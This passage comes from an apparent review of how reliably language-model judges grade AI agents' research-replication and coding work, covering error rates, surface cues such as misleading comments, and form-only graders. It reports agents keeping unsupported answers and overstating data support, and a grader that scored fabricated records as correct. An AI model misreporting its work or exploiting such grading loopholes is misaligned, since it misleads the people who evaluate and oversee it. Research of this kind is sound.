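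*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, measures both error rates directly. For each of the 109 criteria that its judge grades, it has one example that clearly meets the criterion and another into which the task's author has introduced a violation. The judge graded each example three times. It wrongly failed the clean examples in 1 of 327 verdicts and wrongly passed the flawed ones in 11 of 327, so t is about 0.997 and f about 0.034. At these rates, a true pass rate of 0.20 would appear as roughly 0.23.

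These error rates are much lower than JudgeEval's results suggest for PaperBench, but the test was easier in that its violations were unambiguous, although not trivial to detect. Real submissions contain borderline cases, so *MBABench-2.0* also tests its judge on agents' actual attempts. Paired examples would suit replication benchmarks too. For the binning criterion in the previous section, one version of the code could rescale the rewards and the other could clip them, with everything else the same.

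### Consistency is not accuracy

Running a judge several times on the same submission measures its consistency, and having a second model grade the submission measures agreement between judges. Both are much cheaper than checking whether the verdicts are correct, because neither requires an expert. But high scores on both measures don't show that the verdicts are correct, since two judges that passed every criterion would be perfectly consistent and would always agree with each other.

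*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of agreement on a benchmark named *Into the Unknown*. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up paper to each of 15 recent scientific papers, and the judge graded the 135 submissions. The benchmark does not test replication, but its integrity criteria overlap with code faithfulness because they include whether the method described in the agent's paper matches the agent's code and whether the reported numbers come from recorded results.

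The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times and gave the same verdict each time on 90% of the criteria. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. In this sample, GPT-6 Astra's repeat gradings agreed with each other on 93–99% of criteria. Claude Opus 5.5's agreed on 98–100%, but it graded only four of the submissions more than once.

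The judges agreed with each other less often, on 82.3% of criteria. Kappa was 0.51, which implies they would have agreed on about 64% by chance. On the integrity criteria alone, agreement was 81.2% and kappa was 0.38. The second judge was more lenient on these criteria, with a failure rate 5.4 percentage points lower than the official judge's. It passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, while the official judge passed six.

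A difference of five points per criterion could double the number of passes because a submission had to meet all of its roughly 18 integrity criteria to pass. If a submission had a 90% chance of passing each of 18 independent criteria, it would pass all of them 15% of the time, compared with 40% of the time if the chance were 95%. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows why an all-or-nothing result is so sensitive to the choice of judge. The same difference would move PaperBench's weighted average by only about five points.

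Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't have people settle the 438 verdicts on which the judges differed, so nobody knows which judge was closer to an expert. The judges also ran in different software with different restrictions on file access, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. It does show that two judges can each repeat their own verdicts almost perfectly while one passes twice as many submissions as the other, which means at least one of them must often have been wrong.

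### When the experts disagree

Expert verdicts are the best available standard for a judge, but experts don't always agree with each other. In *ReplicatorBench*, the social-science benchmark, three people with research experience graded each of 128 checkpoints, the benchmark's equivalent of criteria. The checkpoints covered how agents designed a replication, ran it and interpreted the results. The graders' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.591, which *ReplicatorBench* describes as moderate. Alpha resembles kappa but works with more than two graders and with graded scores.

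Two models then graded the same work. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.659, and GPT-5's at 0.525. The two models' scores correlated with each other at only 0.403. These correlations aren't directly comparable with JudgeEval's F1 scores, and neither are the correlations with human ratings that Seo and colleagues use to test their judge.

ReplicatorBench used GPT-4o as its main judge and GPT-5 as a check. GPT-5, the newer model, matched the graders less well than GPT-4o. A stronger model may apply a stricter or simply different standard, but it is hard to tell whether that standard is worse because the graders disagreed with each other. Their disagreement also limits how high any judge's correlation with them can be.

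The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.403 with each other, so combining them might have worked better than choosing one. If both sets of scores were put on the same scale and averaged, the correlation with the human scores would be (0.659 + 0.525) ÷ √(2 + 2 × 0.403), or about 0.71, which is higher than either model achieved alone. A less accurate second judge can therefore be useful if it makes different mistakes.

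Agreement was higher when the judge only had to decide whether two short pieces of text had the same meaning, which is much easier than deciding whether a replication plan is sound. GPT-4o compared facts that an agent had extracted from papers with an expert's version. Across 53 extracted items from six papers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

### Why a ranking can hold when the scores are wrong

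ReplicatorBench also used both models to grade four agents on the whole benchmark. The results for two stages, each scored out of 100, show that the choice of judge can affect scores and rankings differently. The agent plans the replication in the design stage and decides what the results mean for the original claim in the interpretation stage.

| Agent's model | Design, GPT-4o as judge | Design, GPT-5 as judge | Interpretation, GPT-4o as judge | Interpretation, GPT-5 as judge |
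|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.8 | 54.2 | 94.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 | 79.4 | 54.0 | 91.3 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.2 | 42.7 | 87.0 | 73.6 |

For design, GPT-5 scored every agent 25 to 30 points lower than GPT-4o did, but ranked them in the same order. The two judges therefore agree on which agent plans best, but their scores would lead to very different conclusions about whether that agent's plans are good enough to use. For interpretation, the order changed as well, and o3 fell from first place to third.

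The formula for the observed pass rate explains the first pattern. If a judge has the same t and f for every agent, and t is higher than f, then q rises with p, so a better agent gets a better score even if all the scores are wrong. The observed gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by t − f, so it takes more runs to distinguish similar agents. If the error rates differ between agents, as in the example of agents A and B, the judge may also rank them in the wrong order.

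Repeated grading doesn't solve this. It reduces random variation, so the average settles closer to q, which may still be far from p. In the MBABench-2.0 test, most errors were random. The judge made a mistake in at least one of three runs on 11 of the 218 examples, but in two or more runs on only one, so a majority vote would have corrected the other ten. If a judge misunderstands a criterion in the same way every time, a vote won't correct the mistake. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting improved their judges, but with diminishing returns.

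The margins of error on benchmark scores also don't account for consistent errors by the judge. The standard error of 0.8 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's PaperBench score reflects how much the score varied across three sets of runs. If the judge had given each set the same ten undeserved points, the standard error would be just as small.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found a stable ranking, at least for groups of agents. Both judges found the fewest integrity failures in submissions from OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then those built on open-weight models. With only three groups, though, two judges that ordered them at random would agree one time in six. The difference in leniency between the judges may also have varied by group. Compared with the official judge, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 8.6 percentage points fewer criteria for Anthropic's agents, 3.8 fewer for the open-weight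 agents and 2.2 fewer for OpenAI's. It may favour agents from its own developer, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the official judge comes from one of the other developers.

To settle such a question, experts would have to grade a fairly large sample of each agent's work. If they identified 100 unmet criteria and the judge had passed 17 of them, the 95% margin of error on its false-pass rate would be about seven points. In the earlier illustration with an observed pass rate of 0.30, the true rate could then be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.28 because of that uncertainty alone. The real range would be wider because criteria from the same submission tend to share errors.

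## How a judge credits code that is not there

Agreement figures show how often a judge is wrong, but not why. Finding the causes would require reading a replication judge's explanations and counting the statements that the submission doesn't support. Three searches of a large preprint server found no such audit. The closest thing to one is a check on the verdicts, though not the explanations, of RECLAIM's judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Salunkhe and colleagues compared those verdicts with the verdicts of human graders who hadn't seen the judge's scores, and found an F1 of 0.82 on whether each run had reproduced the paper's result.

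The evidence on causes is therefore indirect. It comes from models that judged short programs, simulation code and data analyses.

| Route to a false pass | What researchers have measured | What remains conjecture for replication |
|---|---|---|
| The judge never saw the relevant file | Agents often keep an answer after the evidence for it has gone | Judges pass criteria whose code they can't see |
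| Names, comments or a README stand in for the code | Comments and variable names change verdicts on short programs | The size of the effect on whole repositories |
| The judge fills gaps from the paper or from memory | Agents' prior knowledge competes with the data in front of them | Judges attribute the paper's method to the submission |
| The grader checks form instead of content | A scoring script gave invented records the same score as correct ones | How often a language model makes the same mistake |

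### The judge never saw the file

SimpleJudge sometimes has to grade a function without receiving the file that contains it, and nobody seems to have published how often it marks the criterion as met anyway.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents that analyse biological data in a similar situation. They took 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells and removed the evidence for the correct answer from the data files. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, but they had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

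When the evidence was missing, Claude agents said in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. This was partly because they had to choose one of the options. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit that agents earned for the original answer fell by more than half, while their accuracy on the intact data didn't change.

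These agents answered multiple-choice questions rather than grading code, but SimpleJudge must also choose between fixed options, 1 and 0. A third verdict for "cannot tell from these files" might therefore prevent some of its false passes and false fails.

### Names and comments stand in for the code

The invented `bin_reward` function from the PaperBench example cuts rewards off at 0 and 1 when it should rescale them. An agent working from the paper might well have added a docstring, a description at the top of a function that doesn't change what the code does:

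```python
def bin_reward(reward, bins=32):
    """Rescale the reward to [0, 1] and sort it into 32 bins."""
    clipped = min(max(reward, 0.0), 1.0)
    return min(int(clipped * bins), bins - 1)
```

A judge that relied on the docstring would pass the criterion.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how much such surface features affect verdicts. For each of five programming languages, they collected 200 beginner-level contest problems, each with one correct and one wrong human-written solution. They removed all comments, then tested six superficial changes that did not alter what the program does. Six models judged the programs without tests or a reference solution. The table shows the percentage of wrong Python programs that four of these models passed, calculated from the models' reported accuracy.

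| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 36.5 | 19.3 | 16.5 |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 49.0 | 48.2 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39.2 | 39.8 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 44.6 | 48.2 | 31.0 | 18.1 |
| One unused function added | 32.8 | 43.2 | 19.8 | 17.2 |
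| Comment implying a beginner | 29.0 | 32.2 | 13.2 | 15.1 |
| Comments describing a different task | 17.5 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 7.0 |

The comment "correct code" raised every judge's false-pass rate by at least 11 points. It also made the judges pass more of the correct programs, so a single accuracy figure can hide the increase in false passes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the Python programs, half of which were correct, rose slightly, from 72% to 74%. The effect would be worse on a replication benchmark, where most criteria are unmet. If a submission met 20% of its criteria and the comment had the same effect on each verdict, its score would rise by about 16 points, 12 of them from unmet criteria.

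Replacing descriptive variable names with random letters increased false passes for all four judges, so the experiment doesn't show that descriptive names mislead judges into passing wrong code. Moon and colleagues suggest that the models may take long, strange names as a sign of sophistication. Another possibility is that judges use names to work out what a program is meant to do and find fewer mistakes without them.

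Extra code had a clearer effect in larger amounts. With eight unused functions, which made the programs more than five times as long, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 37%. An agent's repository may contain a lot of code unrelated to a given criterion, though a judge that sees the whole repository also has more chances to detect that a function is unused.

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before scoring. This cut the average shift on wrong programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

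None of the six changes pairs a wrong program with a comment that accurately describes what the program should do, as the docstring above does. This pairing is probably the most common case in replication, because an agent can take its comments straight from the paper. The judges are also old models, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, provide some evidence that they are. They collected 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow, and made a faulty copy of each by flipping a sign, adding a spurious term or disabling a step. The faulty programs still ran. Each program came in four versions: with its original comments, without comments, with misleading comments from a program for a different type of equation, and with meaningless names and no comments. Two Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, first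 read the code and judged whether the physics was valid. They could then take up to six actions, such as running a modified simulation, before giving a final verdict.

Misleading comments did the most harm to the older model when it ran without extended reasoning. Even after running the code, it accepted only 25% of the valid programs, so the comments mainly caused it to reject programs that should have passed. Changes to comments and names had little effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash. With extended reasoning, it was right 93% of the time when it read the code without running it. Berman and colleagues warn that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to better reasoning.

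They also checked the model's explanations, which makes theirs the most direct measurement of evaluator hallucination among these studies. They took only the cases where the model had correctly judged a program invalid, and used another language model to compare the explanation with the code. At the high reasoning setting, 21% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations contained a false claim about the code, and 31% missed every planted defect. The model often identified the effects of a flipped sign in the output but attributed them to another part of the program. Gemini 3.7 Flash made false claims in 3.2% of cases and always identified at least one of the altered lines.

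So a correct verdict can rest on a hallucinated reason and still count as a success in an F1 score. The rates may not apply to replication, since the programs were textbook-style implementations of well-known equations. The counting was also done by a language model, which makes errors of its own. Even a 3% rate would mean false claims in about 13 explanations on a rubric with 416 criteria.

A README could mislead a judge in the same way as a comment. Zhang and Li cite earlier work in which agents' claims to have finished a task misled language-model judges. RECLAIM's judge is told to treat the agent's final report as unverified claims, and Salunkhe and colleagues note that the judge in a 2026 reproduction challenge was given a similar instruction. The precaution is sensible, but neither judge appears to have been tested without it, so it's unclear how many false passes it prevents.

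### The judge fills the gap from the paper or from memory

A replication judge reads a description of the correct method just before it reads the code. SimpleJudge also writes its own description of a correct solution first, and it might then attribute part of that description to the submission. In the example of the classifier whose consistency term is always zero, the judge described a comparison between two sets of predictions, which matches the paper's method but not the submitted code.

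Memory could also lead a judge to credit missing code. A model trained on thousands of implementations of a common training method can predict what the next function usually contains. PaperBench's papers date from 2024, so a judge released in 2026 could also have been trained on the papers themselves, the authors' code and later discussions of both.

No study in this area has measured either effect in a replication judge. However, Zhang and Li show that agents can rely on prior knowledge even when the evidence contradicts it. The Claude agents answered 95% of the biology questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. When Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different option, the agents switched to that option in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

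To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced all gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless labels. The agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27% when they had no data but barely changed when they had it, so they were able to do the analysis. When the evidence pointed to a different option, they followed it in 93% of runs, compared with 58% when they could see the real names.

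It was partly reasonable for the agents to distrust data that contradicted established biology, because a scientist might do the same. This doesn't apply to a judge, whose task is to report what the submission contains, however unlikely that is.

Berman and colleagues ran a second experiment that is closer to comparing a paper with code. Eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) received four accounts of the same physical system: the code, the equations, a description in words and the numerical output. Sometimes one of the four was wrong. The models reported a disagreement in 63% of cases where the code was wrong, a lower rate than for errors in any of the other three. They also reported a disagreement in 47% of cases where all four agreed, so faulty code raised the rate by only 16 percentage points.

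Berman and colleagues suggest that errors in the equations were easier to detect because the models had memorised the standard forms. Code varies more in style, so the models have less to match it against. That would be a problem for replication, where the code is the part most likely to be wrong. But these models did worse than the Gemini models did on single programs, and the tasks are too different for the comparison to show how a leading judge would do here.

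### The grader checks form instead of content

A grader can also pass work because it looks complete. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in the paper's own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download pages of trade-style records from a simulated data service, remove duplicates and summary rows, handle connection errors, and submit the cleaned records with a report and a log. The original grader, a fixed script rather than a language model, scored submissions on six qualities, including correctness and completeness, but never compared the records with the true ones. It judged correctness by checking whether the number of records matched the number in the agent's own report, and robustness by looking for a retry in the log.

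Zhang and colleagues gave the script three prepared submissions. The correct records scored 0.987, and so did invented records with a consistent report, although F1 against the true records was 1.0 for the correct set and 0.0 for the invented one. An empty data file with a tidy report and log scored 0.648. In a related test, correct records lost 0.398 when the report contradicted them. If they started from the same 0.987, their score fell to 0.589, below that of the empty file.

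This result doesn't show how often a language model would make the same mistake, since a model could open the records and notice that they were invented. But any grader that follows a criterion exactly will pass a fabricated report if the report alone can satisfy that criterion. PaperBench has a similar loophole for copied numbers, because its judge grades a results table without seeing the code that produced it.

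Language models that review whole papers can also miss fabricated or unsupported claims. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a benchmark whose automated review accepted 10 of 45 papers written by AI systems. When people reviewed those ten, 59% of their reviews reported such claims.

Zhang and Li tested language-model judges more directly, using the runs in which they had reversed the evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the question, the benchmark's answer and a condensed record of the agent's analysis, then scored the run. The benchmark's answer was the original one, which the edited data no longer supported. Zhang and Li calculated how often a run that followed the new evidence outscored one that didn't, counting ties as half. A good judge would get close to 1, and random scoring would give 0.5.

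The two judges scored 0.12 and 0.10, about the same as the benchmark's automatic score of 0.11. They nearly always preferred the agent that had ignored the evidence, largely because they had been told that the outdated answer was correct. They could see the analysis, including any statement by the agent that evidence was missing, but this made almost no difference. When Zhang and Li instructed them to grade whether the answer followed from the data, both scored above 0.7. The agents' own reports were surprisingly informative. Agents claimed full support from the data in 84% of the runs where they followed the reversed evidence and in 13% of those where they kept the original answer.

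For replication, this suggests that a judge may give more weight to the expected answer in its prompt than to the evidence in the submission. If a rubric states the accuracy the paper reached and the submission reports the same figure, the judge might not check whether the run produced it. An explicit instruction to check would probably help, but even with the new prompt the judges gave some credit for answers whose evidence was gone. A judge may also find a problem and not act on it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports that one auditor's scores stayed too high after it had flagged critical faults.

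### The judge invents a defect

A judge can also hallucinate a fault that the code doesn't have, which causes false fails. Suppose an agent's function rescales the rewards correctly, but the judge fails it for not handling missing values. Neither the paper nor the criterion mentions missing values, so the judge has added a requirement.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, classified 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting correct functions. Most of the explanations made a false claim about what the code did or should do. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable example. Another 14% added a requirement to the task, 13% claimed an error at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early, and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

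The wording of the prompt greatly affected some models. Jin and Chen tested three versions of the prompt. One asked only whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked the model to explain and repair any code it rejected. The table shows the percentage of correct functions that each of three models rejected on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems.

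| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |

GPT-4o gave four false passes with the shortest prompt and none with the longest, but its false fails rose from 43 to 120. If a submission met half of its criteria and GPT-4o graded them with these error rates, switching from the shortest prompt to the longest would lower its score from about 38% to 13%.

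Judges can still reasonably be asked to explain their verdicts. In the longest prompt, the model gave its verdict first, so the explanation couldn't inform it, and the request for a repair may have implied that something was broken. SimpleJudge explains before it scores. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asking for a reason made little difference to GPT-4-turbo, whose kappa on Java functions was 0.17 with a reason and 0.16 without. One of Jin and Chen's smaller models, Mistral Small 3.1, became more lenient when it had to explain its verdicts.

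These studies also disagree about which error is more common. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o passed only 2% of the faulty functions in Jin and Chen's version of HumanEval, but it passed 37% of the wrong Python programs in the experiment by Moon and colleagues. GPT-4-turbo passed 50% of the wrong Java functions in the earlier study. Both the prompts and the code differ. Jin and Chen's faulty functions were working solutions with a planted bug, whereas the wrong contest programs were genuine attempts by people who presumably thought they were right. An agent's mistakes in a replication are probably more like the genuine attempts, so the low false-pass rate on planted bugs is weak evidence that a judge would catch them.

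### Checking the explanation against the code

One way to catch these errors is to treat the judge's explanation as a list of claims and look for each claim in the code. *HalluJudge* does this for comments that a language model writes when it reviews a change to a program. It uses this rule:

G(c) = 1 if some part of the code change directly supports the claim c, and 0 otherwise

A comment counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims has no support in the code change, written G(c) = 0. In one example, a change makes a program look up a user without waiting for the result. The comment warns that attackers could insert commands into a database query, a common danger in web software. The change contains no database query, so the claim is unsupported.

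The check needs no reference solution, because the code under review is the evidence. To test it, the developers had researchers label 143 comments on changes to internal code at the software company Atlassian. The researchers labelled 32 (22%) as hallucinated. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.84 before they settled their differences.

The best version of HalluJudge used Gemini 3 and reached an F1 of 0.85. Its prompt told the model to look for evidence for and against the comment being grounded, match each claim with specific lines, and then decide. A simple prompt that asked for a single score reached 0.82 at about two thirds of the cost, or $0.009 per comment. The weakest combination, GPT-5.1 with five worked examples, reached 0.67. That is lower than the 0.69 implied by its published precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.64, so the figures are probably averages over grounded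 and hallucinated comments. The F1 on hallucinated comments alone could be lower, since they were the minority.

A second test, on comments in everyday use, was less convincing. Developers gave a thumbs-up to 66% of the 557 comments they rated, and the share was only slightly higher, at 67–72%, among those that HalluJudge labelled as grounded. A thumbs-down can mean that a comment was accurate but unhelpful, so this is a weak test of whether HalluJudge detects hallucinations.

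The same method could work on a replication judge's explanations. In the classifier example, a checker would look for the comparison that the judge described, find only `consistency = 0.0`, and flag the claim. This would catch a hallucination whether it came from a misleading comment, the paper or the model's memory. But the code changes in HalluJudge's test averaged only 52 lines, and a submission can be hundreds of times longer.

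Claims that something is missing are harder to check. If the judge states that the submission never lowers the learning rate, no single line can support it, so the checker has to search every file. A checker given the same incomplete selection of files as the judge would repeat the judge's mistake.

The method also can't detect an error when everything the judge states about the code is true. Suppose the judge passes `bin_reward` with the explanation, "The function limits the reward to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down." The code does all of this, but the verdict is a false pass because the paper requires rescaling. A checker couldn't learn this from the submission alone. Berman and colleagues could count the defects their models missed only because they had planted them. To find a missed defect in an agent's code, a checker needs an independent standard for what the code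 should do.

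## Grading from the paper alone or against the authors' code

The authors' repository is an obvious candidate for that standard because it shows how they implemented their method. If they haven't released their code, a judge has to grade from the paper alone. Paper2Code is the best-known attempt to measure how much a judge's scores change without the authors' code.

### Paper2Code's two protocols

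Seo and colleagues wrote one protocol for each situation. The judge in both is o3-mini at high reasoning effort, and it works through nearly the same steps:

1. It reads the paper and lists the components that a faithful implementation needs, such as algorithms, preprocessing steps and evaluation procedures.
2. In the reference-based protocol only, it studies the authors' repository to see how they implemented each component.
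3. It looks for the components in the submission and writes a critique of each mismatch, naming the files and functions involved.
4. It labels each critique as high, medium or low severity.
5. It gives the whole submission a score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

The judge does this several times for each submission, for example eight, and the final score is the average.

In the invented classifier, the consistency term that is always zero would be a high-severity fault because it is part of the main loss function. Faulty preprocessing would usually be medium severity, and a wrong learning-rate schedule or a different random seed would be low. Unlike PaperBench's weights, these labels don't enter a formula. The judge sets how much a high-severity fault lowers the score, so two runs could list the same faults and give different scores.

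When the authors' code is available, each critique pairs a function from their repository with one from the submission. If their repository is too long for the judge, a model first selects the most relevant files to serve as the only reference. This selection carries the same risk as SimpleJudge's file selection, but it was probably rarely needed, since the benchmark includes only repositories of fewer than 70,000 tokens.

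### The case for grading from the paper alone

Seo and colleagues compared the two protocols on their benchmark of 90 machine-learning papers and found a correlation of 0.79. They call this a rank correlation, but the figure is Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. They conclude that reference-free grading is a reliable proxy for reference-based grading and can be used alone to measure code quality.

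They also compared both protocols with human judgements on 21 further papers. The first author of each paper ranked ten anonymised repositories in groups of three or four. The table shows the rank correlation between the human and model scores.

| Judge | Reference-based | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Adding the authors' code improved the correlation for both judges, but only by 0.05 and 0.03. Without a margin of error, it's hard to tell whether such small differences are real. Switching from GPT-4o to o3-mini made almost as much difference as adding the code.

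The protocols also agreed on which systems were best. The judge scored five systems on the papers that people ranked. PaperCoder, built by Seo and colleagues, plans a repository before writing it file by file. Two simpler versions wrote all the code in one go, from either the full paper or just its abstract. The other two, ChatDev and MetaGPT, are general systems for writing software.

| System | Reference-based | Reference-free | Difference |
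|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder | 3.66 | 4.55 | 0.89 |
| Full paper, one go | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.91 |
| ChatDev | 2.68 | 3.82 | 1.14 |
| MetaGPT | 2.61 | 3.39 | 0.78 |
| Abstract only, one go | 2.26 | 2.94 | 0.68 |

Both protocols ranked the systems in the same order, so the paper alone seems to be enough to tell which of these systems writes the most faithful code. But grading without a reference raised scores by 0.68 to 1.14 points, depending on the system. ChatDev gained the most, which narrowed the gap between it and the system above it from 0.32 to 0.09. Two systems that started closer together could have switched order.

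### Scores near the top of the scale

A correlation of 0.79 leaves about 38% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. It also probably comes from a mix of weak and strong systems, where any judge that can tell the two apart will do fairly well. The two scores for a single submission may be far apart. In *DevBench* (2026), a test of how well models complete code, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human graders' scores, but the judge and the humans disagreed widely in 50 of 450 cases (11%).

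Generated code also looks much better when it is graded without the authors' code as a reference. On the benchmark's 30 papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), PaperCoder scored 3.72 with the reference and 4.73 without it. The authors' own repositories scored 4.80 without a reference, only 0.07 points above PaperCoder. The gaps at the other two conferences were 0.11 and 0.06.

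Seo and colleagues didn't score the authors' code in the reference-based protocol, since that would mean comparing it with itself. An identical copy should get a 5 under the protocol's definition, which would put PaperCoder 1.28 points behind. PaperCoder therefore still looks far behind the authors under this protocol, although it looks almost level with them when graded from the paper alone.

If the judge gave only fours and fives, PaperCoder's average of 4.73 would mean that 73% of its scores were fives, compared with 80% for the authors' code. Scores this high leave little room to show that one repository is better. Seo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two and take this as a sign that PaperCoder's code is close to the authors' in quality, but a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 would produce the same result.

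Other results from the same project suggest that PaperCoder's code was less complete than its score of 4.73 implies. People who listed the papers' key elements found that PaperCoder had implemented 80% of those in the method and 79% in the evaluation. On PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only code, PaperCoder scored 45% with the same underlying model. That benchmark uses different papers, and its rubrics cover far more detail than a single score can, but a system that earns less than half the credit on a detailed rubric is unlikely to be making only minor mistakes elsewhere.

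One of PaperCoder's failures shows why a judge with only the paper might be too generous. The paper it was implementing gave a very simplified description of the loss function, so PaperCoder probably built the wrong loss, and the model didn't train as intended. A judge that reads only the same description has no more information about the correct loss than PaperCoder had, whereas the authors' repository would contain the missing detail.

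The scores are still hard to interpret when the judge sees the authors' code. In another experiment, Seo and colleagues removed the methodology section from 30 papers before PaperCoder wrote the code, and the average score fell only from 4.26 to 3.75. The model may have inferred the method from the rest of the paper, or the judge may have rewarded plausible code. Seo and colleagues label these scores as reference-based, but 4.26 is well above PaperCoder's reference-based scores in the main results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

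### How the papers, judge and rankings affect the comparison

The choice of papers may have made reference-free grading look better than it is. Seo and colleagues had GPT-4o score the repositories of all candidate papers, then kept the 30 highest-scoring from each conference. This favours repositories that a language model can easily match to the paper. For such papers, the authors' code adds relatively little to what the judge can infer without it, so the two protocols should agree more than they would on a random sample. The selection probably also raised the authors' average of 4.80.

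The judge, o3-mini, also wrote PaperCoder's code, and models may give higher scores to text that resembles their own. This is less of a concern when comparing PaperCoder with its rivals, because o3-mini was the default model throughout the experiments and any bias would raise their scores too. The bias would not raise the score of the authors' code, so it could have narrowed the 0.07-point gap between that code and PaperCoder's.

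To check for favouritism, Seo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the code for 30 of the papers. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with o3-mini's, which they consider strong evidence against favouritism. The correlation is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one company's models, but it can't rule out scores that are uniformly too high. *DevBench* reduces the problem by using a judge from a different provider than any of the models it tests and by hiding which model wrote each answer.

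The human rankings are a weaker check on code faithfulness than they appear. The authors knew their papers well, but they took about 45 minutes to evaluate ten repositories, or less than five minutes each, while PaperBench's experts needed tens of hours for one. When the authors explained why they chose their favourites, 16 responses mentioned completeness, 13 clean structure and only 8 faithfulness to the paper. A judge could therefore agree with the authors fairly often by rewarding code that looks tidy and complete.

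The human scores also can't settle which protocol's scores are at the right level, even though PaperCoder's human score of 4.76 is much closer to its reference-free 4.55 than to its reference-based 3.66. Seo and colleagues converted the human rankings into scores by giving 5 points for first place, 3 for second and 1 for third, so the best of three bad repositories would also get a 5. PaperCoder's 4.76 means that it usually ranked first against ChatDev and MetaGPT, but doesn't measure how many mistakes its code contained.

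### Three scores for the same code

In *AUTOREPRODUCE*, Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked people for scores instead of rankings, so their results are more informative about score levels. Their system, also named AutoReproduce, studies related papers and their code, then writes, runs and debugs its own code. For each of the 13 papers in their benchmark, they cut the authors' repository down to its core and reran it to check that it worked.

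Their judge, o1, gives each submission three scores out of 100:

- For the paper-level score, the judge first extracts five key points from the paper, ideally three on the method, one on the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and one on the training set-up. It then gives the code up to 20 points for each, without seeing the reference code.
- For the code-level score, it compares the submission with the reference code on overall structure, model details, training details and the experimental procedure, for up to 25 points each.
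- For the mixed-level score, it grades the same five key points but uses the reference code to see how the authors implemented each one.

Five students also graded code from several systems out of 20. The table converts their averages to percentages.

| System and model | Paper-level | Code-level | Mixed-level | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, GPT-4o | 57.3 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 90.4 | 47.5 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
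| AutoReproduce, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 54.1 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| AutoReproduce, o3-mini | 90.9 | 58.5 | 75.2 | 73.1 |

The paper-level scores are 13 to 24 points above the human scores, the code-level scores are 11 to 19 points below them, and the mixed-level scores are within six points of them. As in Paper2Code, the judge without a reference gave the better systems nearly the same high score. It scored PaperCoder half a point below AutoReproduce with the same model, while the students' scores put the gap at about seven points. The mixed-level gap was 15 points, so adding the reference may have exaggerated the difference between the two systems.

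The paper-level scores also didn't show how much more often AutoReproduce's code ran than PaperCoder's (92% of cases compared with 18%). The two systems may differ less in how faithfully their code follows the paper, because AutoReproduce runs and debugs its code and PaperCoder doesn't. Zhao and colleagues found that most errors in the two systems' code came from data of the wrong shape inside the model, and one such error can stop a program even if the rest of it follows the paper.

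Zhao and colleagues also calculated how closely each score followed the human scores across the papers.

| Score | ChatDev, GPT-4o | PaperCoder, o3-mini | AutoReproduce, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AutoReproduce, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-level | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Code-level | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Mixed-level | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

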